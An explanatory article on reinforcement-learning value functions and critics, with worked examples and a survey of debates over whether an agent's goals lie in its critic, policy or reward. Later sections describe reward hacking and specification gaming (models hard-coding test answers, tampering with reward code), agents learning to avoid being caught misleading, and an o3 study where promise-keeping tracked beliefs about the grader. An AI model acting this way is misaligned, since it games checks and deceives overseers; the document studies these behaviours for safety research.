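# Learned value functions and critics as carriers of an agent's goals

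## What value functions and critics are

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Many such agents also learn a value function, an estimate of how much future reward to expect from their current situation. The neural network that computes this estimate is called the critic. A chess program's critic might rate the current position 0.8, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The number rises when the agent's prospects improve and falls when they worsen, and anyone with access to the network can read it at every move. This raises the question of whether the estimate is what the agent wants.

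### States, rewards and returns

At each time step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, and receives a reward and a new state. The state is the information the agent has available when choosing an action. The policy is its rule for choosing, usually a probability for each available action in each state. The reward is a single number that comes from outside the agent, either from the environment or from a formula that a designer wrote.

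The choice of reward affects what a value function learns to predict. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained one agent design on seven Atari video games. The network's input was the last four frames of the screen, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and the agent had between 4 and 18 actions, depending on the game. The reward was based on the change in the game score. Because the scale of scores varies greatly between games, the researchers counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1 during training, and they acknowledged that the agent could not then distinguish large gains from small ones. The network therefore learned to predict a tally of scoring events, which is close to the score but not the same.

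Agents have to trade rewards now against rewards later, and the return puts both on one scale:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next step, r₂ the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. A reward a hundred steps away keeps about 37 percent of its weight when γ is 0.99, but only about 0.003 percent when γ is 0.9.

The discount factor γ is often a technical convenience rather than a sign that the designer cares less about later rewards. In *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) wanted simulated robots to maximise total undiscounted reward. They put γ into the learning algorithm only because distant rewards make the training signal noisy, and they accepted some bias in exchange. They describe discounting by γ as roughly equivalent to ignoring effects much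 further away than 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about a hundred steps when γ is 0.99. A critic trained this way therefore gives less weight to later rewards than its designers' objective does.

### Value, action value and advantage

The value function V gives the expected return from a state, on the assumption that the agent follows a given policy from there on. The action-value function Q does the same for a state and an action together: it is the expected return if the agent takes this action now and follows the policy afterwards. The difference between them is the advantage:

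A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

An action's advantage is positive when the action is better than what the policy does on average in that state, and negative when it is worse.

Reward and value are easy to confuse, and *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026), a recent textbook, lists this confusion first among practical pitfalls. A reward applies to a single step, while a value is a forecast of future reward, so a state that never yields any reward can have a high value because it leads to states that do. The value function, a mathematical object, is also distinct from the critic, the network that approximates it. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) point out in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* that people often call the critic "the value function" because its job is to model that function. The shorthand is harmless as long as the critic is accurate. When it isn't, the learned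 estimate differs from the true value function, which is fixed by the environment, the reward, the discount and the policy.

Strictly speaking, an agent has a critic only if it also has a separate policy network, the actor, for the critic to evaluate. Using the term more loosely, for any learned network that estimates V or Q, makes it possible to compare agents of different designs.

### The Bellman equation and the temporal-difference update

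The values of neighbouring states constrain one another. If the agent moves from state s to state s′ and collects r on the way, then under a fixed policy

V(s) = E[ r + γ V(s′) ]

where E stands for the average over the actions the policy might take and the ways the environment might respond. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. It says that the value of where the agent is now equals the reward it expects on the next step plus the discounted value of where it expects to land. A related equation describes the best achievable behaviour instead of the behaviour of some given policy:

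Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

with the maximum running over the actions a′ available in the next state. An agent that knew this Q exactly would need nothing else in order to act optimally. It would take the action with the highest number.

No agent starts out knowing it, and the Bellman equation suggests how to learn. After each step, compare the two sides and shift the left one towards the right:

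V(s) ← V(s) + α ( r + γ V(s′) − V(s) )

The quantity in the brackets is the temporal-difference error, or TD error, written δ (delta). It is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value predicted for the current state. The estimate for s goes up when δ is positive, meaning the step turned out better than the critic predicted, and down when δ is negative. The step size α (alpha) controls how far the estimate moves.

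The target of this update, r + γ V(s′), contains an estimate. Training one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping. The Monte Carlo method instead trains each estimate towards the actual return, which is known only once the episode ends. Bootstrapping allows learning after every step, which is a large advantage in long tasks, but it also means that the network helps to produce its own training targets. Mnih and colleagues contrast this with supervised learning, where the targets are fixed before learning begins. To reduce the immediate feedback between the network's estimates and its targets, they computed the targets from an earlier copy of the network's weights and trained on random samples from a store of the million most recent frames.

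### A corridor worked by hand

For example, suppose an agent starts in state A of a corridor of four states, A, B, C and D, and steps right until it enters D, where the episode ends. It receives a reward of 1 for entering D and 0 for every other step. The discount factor is 0.9, all value estimates start at 0, and the step size α is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with its target.

On the first pass, the steps from A to B and from B to C each have a target of 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so V(A) and V(B) stay at 0. The step from C to D has a target of 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1, so V(C) becomes 1. On the second pass, V(B) is still 0 when the agent leaves A, so V(A) does not change, but the step from B to C now has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and V(B) becomes 0.9. On the third pass, the step from A to B has a target of 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so V(A) becomes 0.81. On the fourth pass, every TD error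 is zero and the estimates no longer change.

| After pass | V(A) | V(B) | V(C) | V(D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

Value has spread backwards from the reward, one state per pass. A Monte Carlo learner would have had all three numbers after one pass, since the returns that followed A, B and C on that pass were 0.81, 0.9 and 1. In practice α is well below 1 because single steps are unreliable in a noisy environment, so value spreads more slowly and each estimate rises over several passes. At α = 0.5, the estimates after three passes are roughly 0.10, 0.45 and 0.88.

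D, the state the agent is trying to reach, has a value of 0 because the episode ends there and no reward can follow. C, the state just before D, has the highest value.

The values also depend on how the agent behaves. Suppose the corridor and reward stay the same, but at each step the agent moves left or right with equal probability (a left step in A leaves it where it is). Solving the Bellman equation for this policy gives values of about 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74 for A, B and C. These are lower than before because the agent takes longer on average to reach the reward, which is therefore discounted more.

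The policy that always steps right also illustrates Q and the advantage. In B, stepping right has a Q of 0.9. Stepping left leads back to A, whose value is 0.81, so its Q is 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, and its advantage is 0.729 − 0.9 = −0.171. Stepping right has an advantage of 0 because the policy always takes that step.

### How an actor and a critic train together

In an actor-critic method the agent has both a policy and a critic, and they learn from the same experience. In its simplest form, training repeats four steps:

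1. The policy gives a probability for each action in the present state s, and the agent draws one action a and takes it.
2. The environment returns a reward r and a next state s′, from which the algorithm computes the TD error δ = r + γ V(s′) − V(s).
3. The algorithm adjusts the critic's weights so that V(s) moves towards r + γ V(s′).
4. It adjusts the policy's weights so that action a becomes more likely in state s if δ was positive, and less likely if δ was negative, in proportion to the size of δ.

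Suppose the coin-flipping agent in the corridor is in B, and its critic has settled on 0.43, 0.52 and 0.74. If the agent steps right, the TD error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.74 − 0.52, or about +0.14. If it steps left, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 0.43 − 0.52, or about −0.14. The policy therefore learns to prefer right. Neither step earns any reward, so everything the policy learns on this step comes from the critic's estimates for the two neighbouring states. As the policy shifts, the critic's estimates climb towards 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and the TD error for stepping right shrinks to zero.

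The TD error can do this work because it is an estimate of the advantage. Schulman and colleagues show that it is right on average if the critic's V is exactly correct, and biased otherwise. They regard bias as the more serious defect of a training signal, since noise averages out with more data whereas a biased signal can lead to a poor policy however much data there is. Their remedy, generalized advantage estimation, is a dial between trusting the critic and trusting the rewards:

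Â = δ₀ + (γλ) δ₁ + (γλ)² δ₂ + …

where δ₀ is the TD error of the present step, δ₁ that of the next, and so on. With λ (lambda) at 0 only the present TD error counts, and the estimate leans on the critic entirely. With λ at 1 the intermediate value estimates cancel, and what remains is the actual return minus V(s). The estimate is then free of bias from the critic's mistakes, but noisy. Most users settle in between.

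*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) built this estimator into PPO, which became a very widely used method. The agent runs for a fixed number of steps, and the algorithm computes an advantage estimate for each step, then makes several rounds of updates on the same batch. PPO's contribution is to limit those updates. Once the new policy's probability for an action has moved more than, say, 20 percent from the old one in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further no longer improves the objective. The algorithm also trains the critic at the same time, to minimise the squared difference between its predictions and their targets. Naderi and colleagues used this recipe for an agent in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. They ran 1,024 copies of the game at once for 64 steps each, which gave 65,536 steps per update,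 with γ at 0.99 and λ at 0.8.

### What the critic does once the agent acts

Agents may use their critics in very different ways, and how an agent uses its critic directly affects whether the critic could carry the agent's goals.

Q-learning, including the deep Q-network (DQN) that Mnih and colleagues introduced, has no separate policy. The DQN takes in the screen and outputs one number for each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest number, except when it moves at random to explore. The share of random moves fell from all moves at the start of training to one in ten after the first million frames. Any change to the numbers, whether deliberate or due to error, immediately changes the agent's behaviour if it changes which action has the highest number. Taking the highest of several noisy estimates also tends to favour those that are too high. This design needs Q because an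 agent with only V can rank its actions only if it knows which state each of them leads to, as a program does in a board game.

Board-game programs do have that knowledge, and the strongest of them use the critic during a search. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, whose network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates the outcome of the game. Before each move, the program simulates many short lines of play from the current position. At each step it favours moves that it has seldom tried, that the network rates as probable, and that have led to positions with a high average v. It then chooses its move according to how often the search visited each candidate. In chess it examined about 80,000 positions per second, against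 70 million for the conventional program Stockfish, and lost none of their 100 games. The critic therefore influences every move, but so do the move probabilities and the search itself.

AlphaZero's critic also learns differently from the corridor's. It is trained to predict the final result of the game (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), with no bootstrapping. Since v is an expected outcome, a value of 0 can mean a certain draw or a position that either side is equally likely to win.

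MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, is not given the rules of the game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) explains that it keeps AlphaZero's style of search but turns each observation into an internal hidden state and plans with a learned model that predicts later states. Its critic evaluates these predicted states, whereas AlphaZero's critic evaluates actual board positions.

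In PPO, the critic usually plays no part in choosing actions. It supplies advantage estimates during training, and the policy alone maps states to actions. In the robot simulations of the 2017 PPO paper, the policy and the value function were separate networks with no shared weights, so deleting the value network after training would not have changed the robots' movements. Developers commonly leave the critic out when they deploy a PPO policy. PPO also allows the policy and critic to share their lower layers. In that case, removing the critic removes only its output, and the policy still uses layers that value prediction helped to shape. Developers also adopted PPO with its critic for language models, and *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) still describes a learned value function as part of PPO in practice, though some language-model training uses no critic.

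There are three main views of where such an agent's goals are. The first places them in what the critic has learned to value, and the second in what the policy is disposed to do. In the third, the reward specifies the goals, and the critic and policy are means of obtaining reward.

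## The view that the critic holds the agent's goals

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, has argued at length that the value function of a brain-like AGI (artificial general intelligence) is what the agent wants. By brain-like AGI he means an AI that uses the learning algorithm of the human brain, which he expects someone to reproduce eventually. In *My AGI safety research* (2025) he classes it as a not-yet-invented form of actor-critic, model-based reinforcement learning. "Model-based" means that the agent plans with a learned model of the world, as MuZero does. He thinks brain-like AGI would have somewhat more in common with the programs that learned Atari and Go than with today's language models.

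The view applies only to agents that plan with a model of the world and consult a separate critic as they plan, and most such agents are hypothetical. It does not apply to a robot whose developers discarded the critic after PPO training, or to current language models, which do not choose their words by consulting a separate critic.

### Beliefs and desires

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes describes two learning algorithms that run side by side. One learns about the world from the senses and finds good plans, given what the agent currently believes and wants. The other, TD learning or something like it, updates desires from reward. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda adds a belief without changing a person's desires, while trying a new activity and enjoying it makes them want to do it again. Depression can have the opposite effect,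 making old pleasures unpleasant so that the person stops wanting them.

The value function in this design scores thoughts. A thought might be a plan, an imagined outcome or a single concept, and it carries the world model's expectations about what would follow. Byrnes sometimes simplifies the scoring to a weighted sum:

V(thought) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x is how strongly the thought activates one concept, and each w is the weight that past rewards have given to that concept.

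One of his examples is a plan to pick the lock of a cabinet and eat the candy inside. Suppose "eating candy" has a weight of 1 and "effort" a weight of −0.5. If the world model assigns the plan a very high probability of success, it might activate "eating candy" at 0.9 and "effort" at 0.4, for a score of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the agent then learns that the cabinet is empty, the activation of "eating candy" drops to 0, the score drops to −0.2, and the agent gives up the plan. The weights have not changed, so the agent wants candy as much as before, but it no longer believes that the cabinet contains any.

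This division of labour is the main reason for calling the value function the agent's desires. Two agents with the same world model but different weights would foresee the same consequences and choose different plans. The weights can also hold a desire that past behaviour does not show. Byrnes wants to visit Paris but has never been, and that desire is a fact about his brain. The reward function plays no direct part in choosing a plan. It responds to what happens, and TD learning then revises the weights. The agent uses its current desires to score even a plan that would change them, so it might try to block the change.

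### Why value differs from reward

Byrnes expects the value function to differ from the reward function, partly because the two take different inputs. A designer might compute reward from a game score or a button press. The value function's inputs are concepts from the world model, many of which do not appear in the reward function. For example, "differentiate both sides of the equation" can acquire a value once the step has proved useful. The same camera image can also have different values for two agents if one sees a person differentiating an equation and the other sees a person writing funny symbols.

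A commenter on a 2021 post by Byrnes objected that nobody should want the two functions to match. A value function should solve the planning problem defined by the reward, which means satisfying the Bellman equation for that reward and the agent's model of the world.

Byrnes accepted the correction. He had been picturing an agent that imagines a plan all the way to its outcome, so that scoring the plan is close to adding up the rewards along it. He changed his claim to say that the value function may differ from the expected sum of rewards. This makes the value function a possibly inaccurate estimate of that sum rather than a different kind of quantity, so what matters is how large the errors are and where they occur. The commenter suggested that a value function should count as aligned with the reward only if it predicts well on average and is never catastrophically wrong.

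### Too much updating or too little

If the critic holds the desires, then TD learning shapes them, a process Byrnes calls "sculpting". He argues that it can shape them too much or too little.

With enough updates, the desires fit the reward function closely, including the parts its designers got wrong. If the reward depends on human approval, a capable agent could obtain approval by kidnapping the raters' families, and a value function that predicted reward accurately would score that plan highly. Researchers call this specification gaming. More accurate learning makes it worse, because the error is in the reward that the agent learns to predict.

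One possible remedy is to stop updating the agent's desires at some point while it goes on learning about the world. Early stopping is a standard technique in machine learning, and it works when a network learns the simple, genuine pattern before the noise. Byrnes doubts that an agent would learn the intended desire first. He thinks "don't be misleading" is no simpler than "don't get caught being misleading", since both require a model of what the other person believes. He expects an agent to learn to avoid getting caught sooner, because people visibly react when they catch a deception. If so, the agent would have the wrong desire from the start, and stopping early would preserve it.

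He therefore looked for ways to block some updates and allow others, and in 2025 he used human compassion as his model. He proposed that people learn how to feel about others mainly when those others are physically present and don't unlearn it when they are absent, and that this is why most people don't gradually learn to cheat friends who are out of sight. He partly retracted this in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026). He now thinks blocking updates produces things like phobias and risk aversion, while compassion depends on a reward that responds to the right thing, such as the belief that someone else is happy.

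Stopping the updates has its own drawbacks. The agent keeps whatever desires it had at the time, which depend on the order of its experiences and perhaps even on the random seed, so its designers can no longer work out its goals from the reward function. Byrnes considers this minor compared with problems with the concepts that the desires attach to. An agent might value "human flourishing" or "corrigibility" (roughly, staying helpful and open to correction). Each is a loose bundle of associations that shifts as the agent learns, and the agent will eventually consider an action that fits some of the associations and violates others. Byrnes's example for corrigibility is talking an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith.

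A person in that position would think it over and find out how they felt, which on Byrnes's account means consulting their innate reward function repeatedly. An agent with frozen desires could not do this. It might form a preference almost at random, or dislike every option and do nothing. It might also replace the old concept with new ones that have no value attached, and end up indifferent. Byrnes thinks people underestimate the danger because "flourishing" is partly a synonym for "good". When they ask whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they draw on their whole moral judgement, which the agent lacks.

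One commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* doubted that an AI would be in such a bad position, because language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases. The commenter also thought that much of human morality comes from culture, which a world model can learn. The commenter's evidence was that for most of history almost nobody objected to slavery, even people who saw slaves suffer every day. Byrnes replied that he might have been thinking about this part of the argument wrongly. He agreed that today's language models are basically fine and attributed this mostly to their training on human text, but he expects brain-like AGI not to learn by that kind of imitation. The size of the problem therefore depends a good deal on whether future agents still get their values from human writing.

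Byrnes has no solution to the dilemma. In December 2025 he wrote about the range of plans between the two extremes, "I kinda think the whole spectrum stinks." By 2026 he leaned towards letting the updates continue. Human desires already keep changing this way, and a capable agent could use foresight to protect the values that matter most to it.

### Reading and editing the critic

Seth Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain, suggests in *Human preferences as RL critic values* (2023) that human preferences are largely the output of a critic. "Value" would then mean almost the same thing for a person as for a reinforcement learning agent. According to Herd, the main benefit of this view is that if an agent's goals are in one component, developers might be able to read and change them there.

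Herd's evidence comes from dopamine, a chemical that brain cells release when things turn out better than expected. In a typical experiment, a light comes on three seconds before a mouse receives a food pellet. As the mouse learns that food follows the light, its dopamine response to the light grows and its response to the pellet fades. If food follows only half the time, the response to the light is about half as large. The TD error in a trained critic behaves similarly. But Herd acknowledges that most of the good data come from animals making short, easy predictions. Nobody has directly measured how such a system handles an abstract idea like freedom, so applying the mouse results to human values is an extrapolation.

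Herd imagines a critic whose output, on a scale from 0 to 1, means roughly "I will pursue what I am now thinking about, with this priority". To give the system a goal, its developers would prompt it to think about, say, helping people get what they want, then raise every weight that leads from the active concepts into the critic. He finds this more promising than rewarding good behaviour and guessing what goals the system has formed. The developers would still need to choose a goal worth having and find the concepts that represent it, and the system's values might shift later, once it was out of their control.

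Byrnes published a similar plan in 2023. The developers would find the concept "human flourishing" in a trained agent's world model and set its value very high. They would then switch off the desire updates, or limit them so that this desire could never weaken and no other desire could become as strong.

The first difficulty is finding the concept. The developers could record which neurons are active when someone in a video says the words "human flourishing", but those neurons might represent a person saying the words. The second difficulty is deciding what value to give every other concept. If they all have a value of zero, the agent has no reason to recharge its battery unless it works out each time that a charged battery serves human flourishing. The developers could let useful steps acquire some value of their own, as TD learning does, but the agent might then come to care about the steps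 at the expense of the goal.

*We have promising alignment plans with low taxes*, a later post, names Byrnes's plan as one of two that stand out for being specific and practical. Byrnes himself has become more pessimistic about it. In *My AGI safety research* he objects that the plan clashes with continuous learning, because the planted desire has to survive every change in the agent's concepts. It also unnerves him that the resulting motivation system would be unlike that of any agent that has ever existed. In 2026 he was "much more pessimistic" about this approach than about designing a better reward function, which he called "by far our most important intervention point". He still thinks the critic holds the agent's goals, but he now prefers shaping them through the reward to writing them into the critic directly.

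### Would a critic learn to value honesty?

*[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?* (2026) argues that training would tend to give a critic the wrong values. If so, being able to read or edit the critic matters more. The post shares Byrnes's view and counts having a "clear critic component which determines the goals of the AI" as an advantage of model-based agents.

Its example is an imaginary chatbot with three parts. The actor proposes a reply, and the model predicts how the user will respond. The critic reads the model's internal activations and predicts the reward, which a person gives based on whether the reply looks harmless, helpful and honest. The chatbot sends the reply if the critic's score is high; otherwise, the actor tries again.

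This critic could learn to favour honesty by lowering the score whenever the text conflicts with what the model takes to be true. The model probably detects such conflicts already, since they help to predict the user's response. But it probably also detects conflicts between the text and what the user believes, and the critic can use those just as easily. Suppose the person giving the reward is the user, and rewards whatever they believe to be true:

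| The reply is | Reward | Predicted by "honest replies score well" | Predicted by "replies the user believes score well" |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, and the user believes it | High | High | High |
| True, but the user thinks it false | Low | High | Low |
| False, but the user believes it | High | Low | High |
| False, and the user thinks it false | Low | Low | Low |

A critic that prefers honesty makes the wrong prediction whenever the user is mistaken. Each time, training weakens that preference and strengthens the critic's preference for saying what the user believes. The post concludes that the preference for honesty would be displaced, and might never form at all.

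No experiment supports this, and the post advises readers to treat its analysis with some skepticism. The argument assumes that the two patterns are about equally easy to learn, which nobody has measured for such a critic. It also assumes that users make mistakes the model can predict. If users were never mistaken, the two middle rows would never occur and training could not distinguish the patterns. Finally, the critic in the example learns from scratch, whereas language models start from human text, which the post says probably contributes significantly to their being mostly nice.

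One suggestion in the post is to instil good values early and stop training the critic before it learns to value reward itself. Both of Byrnes's worries about stopping early apply to this plan. The critic may not learn the good values first, and those values may not survive changes in the agent's concepts.

A commenter on the post added a reason to expect strange values even in an agent that understands the world as people do. The environment's structure shapes the agent's world model, so the model's concepts may resemble human ones. But the critic only has to fit the reward, a single number, and many odd combinations of those concepts could fit it. Another commenter replied that a single number can convey a lot over a whole training run, especially if a capable AI assigns it using explicit criteria.

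### Heroin, daydreams and long plans

A commenter on *Human preferences as RL critic values* offered a counterexample to Herd's proposal. Heroin would be highly rewarding to someone who has never taken it, but it would be wrong to say that this person prefers heroin. The commenter concluded that the person's actual preference is in the actor and is a product of their life so far, and that anyone who examined only the reward circuitry would miss it.

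Herd replied that people who consider taking heroin also foresee withdrawal and degradation, and that the critic gives those outcomes very low scores. He granted that people can act out of habit without involving the critic, but argued that even then the actor does what the critic trained it to do, apart from errors of generalization.

The commenter and Byrnes were partly using "critic" for different things. The commenter meant the circuitry that would respond to heroin if the person took it, which is closer to a reward function. A non-user's learned value function has no such response, because the person has never had the experience that would raise its estimate. The example is therefore strong evidence against equating goals with whatever would produce reward, but it does little to weaken Byrnes's version of the view. He avoids cigarettes because he does not want to become addicted, which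 is a present desire working against a possible future one. Habits are a more serious problem. If the actor can run without the critic, the critic's estimates will not reflect everything the agent is disposed to do.

Another commenter thought that a critic able to value any abstract idea would be too easy to satisfy, since an agent that valued freedom could just daydream about it. Herd answered that imagined outcomes produce weaker signals than real ones, and that real outcomes correct the value of daydreaming. Someone who spends the afternoon imagining fresh meat will be hungry by evening, so the value of imagining it should fall. Herd believed that dopamine works the same way for abstract ideas, but he admitted that this belief rested partly on a finding about rodents that he had not examined closely.

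A reader also objected to Byrnes that the part of the agent that proposes thoughts may develop its own aims. A simple critic evaluates long, unfamiliar plans poorly. The thought-proposing part has more information about the world, and it may form beliefs about the agent's goals and estimate how well each plan would serve them. If those estimates predict reward better than the critic does, TD learning will train the critic to copy them. The critic would then contain little more than a tendency to rely on the agent's beliefs about its own goals.

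Byrnes replied that a belief about goals motivates the agent only if the value function gives it weight. He could define "my utility" as the fraction of shirts on Earth with an odd number of buttons and still feel no urge to increase it. The reader accepted that the motivation for human long-term projects probably comes from elsewhere, such as social approval, but maintained that difficult long-term planning relies mostly on the world model's estimates. On that account, the critic keeps the agent motivated while the world model determines what the agent is trying to achieve. Raising the value of one concept in the critic might then not redirect the agent's long-term plans.

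## The views that place the goals in the policy or in the reward

If an agent can act out of habit, without consulting its critic, some of its goals must be outside the critic. They could be in the policy, the part that chooses actions. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known case for this view in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). They could also be in the reward, since designers state a goal when they decide what to reward.

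### How reward changes a policy

Turner begins with credit assignment. When a reward arrives during training, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to make the computations that led to it more likely in similar situations. In Turner's example, a person goes for pizza with friends after work. Before the first bite, the person may have thought that the shop was nearby, that the evening would be fun, and that they should bite a slice this close to their mouth. The taste produces reward, which strengthens those thoughts. If the person was not thinking about reward, there is no thought about reward to strengthen.

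Turner applies the same reasoning to an AI whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a trash can. While the AI earns its rewards, its network is mostly processing trash, cans and movements, so the button strengthens tendencies that involve those things. If the AI later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, since training never strengthened a tendency to act for the sake of button presses. A capable AI that cared about clearing trash would also foresee that pressing the button would train it to press buttons and leave the trash where it was.

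Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. He expects trained agents to care somewhat about reward, as many people do, but not primarily.

Turner answers the objection that training selects for high reward by arguing that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent is rewarded only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then agents that want reward, want to reach the goal, or want to reach red things will all score the same. He adds that evolution selected for the spread of genes and produced humans who mostly pursue other things. This comparison shows that selecting for an outcome can fail to produce agents that want it, but not how often that happens in neural networks.

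Another objection rests on convergence theorems, which guarantee that certain algorithms end up with the best possible policy for a given reward. One such algorithm spreads value back from a rewarding state to every state that can lead to it, as in the corridor. Turner points out that if a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, a person who learned this way would eventually travel there to take it. Real learners avoid this because they do not try every action. An agent that tried every available action at least once would soon destroy itself, so the theorems do not describe agents in the real world.

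Turner treats reward as a schedule for building useful behaviour, whereas many researchers treat it as a statement of how good each outcome is. For instance, designers often reward a robot for approaching its target because this speeds up learning, not because they care about the approach itself. The essay first concluded that reward is "not an optimization target at all". Turner later softened this to say that reward does not automatically describe what a trained AI values. In 2023 he added a note that the essay is about model-free policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world.

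### What remains for the critic

In PPO, the critic guides updates to the policy. The policy never receives the critic's estimate as an input, and nothing in training requires the policy to represent that estimate or try to raise it. In the corridor, updates based on the critic's estimates trained the policy to step right, but the policy doesn't need to estimate value to do so.

An accurate critic therefore shows what training favoured, but the policy may not pursue the same thing. The critic and the policy can also generalize differently. If a coin is always at the right-hand end of a level during training, as in the CoinRun experiments, the critic might learn to track the coin while the policy learns to run right, or the reverse.

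Turner's argument is strongest for agents like the PPO-trained robot and weaker for other designs. A DQN has no policy apart from its value estimates, so placing its goals in the network that chooses its actions means placing them in the critic. AlphaZero uses both move probabilities and value estimates to choose its moves. Byrnes's view does not cover agents like the robot, so he and Turner are mostly describing different kinds of agent.

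### Can a policy learn to pursue reward?

In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern argued that Turner's conclusion fails even for policy-gradient methods. Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0.

Suppose a simple network with no input and no memory learns to choose the left lever, which gives a reward. Training then stops, and the experimenter moves the reward to the right lever. The network keeps choosing left and gets no reward. It learned an action that used to bring reward, as Turner would expect.

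Now suppose that the same algorithm trains a network with a memory, which receives the history of its own rewards, in an environment where the levers' rewards swap from time to time. After a swap, this network picks the wrong lever perhaps five times before switching. Its weights are frozen, so further training can't explain the switch. The network has learned to infer from its recent rewards which lever is now the right one. According to Gwern, a training algorithm that contains no concept of pursuing reward has produced a policy that pursues it.

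The example shows that a policy can contain something like a value estimate of its own, separate from the critic that trained it. It is weaker evidence about reward optimization in Turner's sense, because the network's only task is to collect the reward and it never has to choose between the task and the reward.

The same problem affects another example from the discussion, AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo. Its search favoured moves with a high estimated chance of winning. It made these estimates partly by playing simulated games to the end and scoring +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. One participant called this optimizing for reward. But AlphaGo could get the +1 only by winning, so it would have played the same moves if it were pursuing victory.

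Seth Herd also replied, arguing that Turner's claim does not apply to the agents that matter most. He expects a capable agent that predicts the results of its actions to optimize for reward, and to do so more accurately as it becomes more capable. Humans are his main example, although he grants that they often seem to behave otherwise. People die for those they love, and most say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a perfectly rewarding life. Herd attributes this to how roughly people add up future rewards. In his account, they picture a few vivid outcomes, and the grief of the family they would leave behind outweighs everything else. A defender of Turner could explain the same refusal by saying that these people care about their families, so the human evidence does not decide between the two views.

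### Evidence from language models

In *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner defends his view against what seems an obvious counterexample, language models that cheat on their tasks. He says that "reward hacking" covers two behaviours. One is specification gaming, such as writing the expected test answers directly into a program. The other is reward optimization, in which a model tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the code that computes it. Turner thinks that almost all observed cases are specification gaming. He cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually led a model towards tampering with its own reward function. The model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

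He has withdrawn one argument from 2022, which assumed that an agent would know nothing about reward early in training, so training could not strengthen thoughts about it. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward optimization more likely than he did, though he still predicts that ordinary training will not produce it spontaneously.

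Some commenters doubted that it matters much whether a model games its tasks or has the reward signal itself as its goal. A deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite, they argued, so the two kinds of model may behave alike. Another commenter replied that developers who expected a model to pursue the signal itself would have to put far more effort into securing the reward function.

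*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research examined successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know how much the model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the grader, the system that scores its answers.

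They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents implied that graders reward a compact way of writing Python loops, while another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The grader gap is the difference in how often the two copies used the compact style. If the first used it in 80 percent of programs and the second in 30 percent, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A model whose style depended on neither belief would have a gap of about zero.

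The gap tended to grow as reinforcement learning went on, but it stayed small when the documents set two other authorities against each other. In one honesty test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded than it had for the early version. To check the method, the researchers also measured a different model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had deliberately trained to cheat. For one coding feature, its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

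These results count against any expectation that trained policies will pay little attention to reward. They do not show reward optimization as Turner defines it, because the models were still doing the task in the style they thought the grader preferred. The measure also cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that if AIs that care about reward are plausible, so are AIs with several similar motivations, and that these carry different risks.

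This evidence is compatible with Turner's account of how training works. If a model already has thoughts about its grader, and those thoughts help it score well, reward will strengthen them. The resulting goal would still be in the policy, and researchers could detect it without consulting a critic.

### The reward hypothesis

The classic statement of the reward view is the reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton proposed in 2004 that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" comes down to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives, the reward. If so, an agent's goal lies in its reward, which the critic only forecasts.

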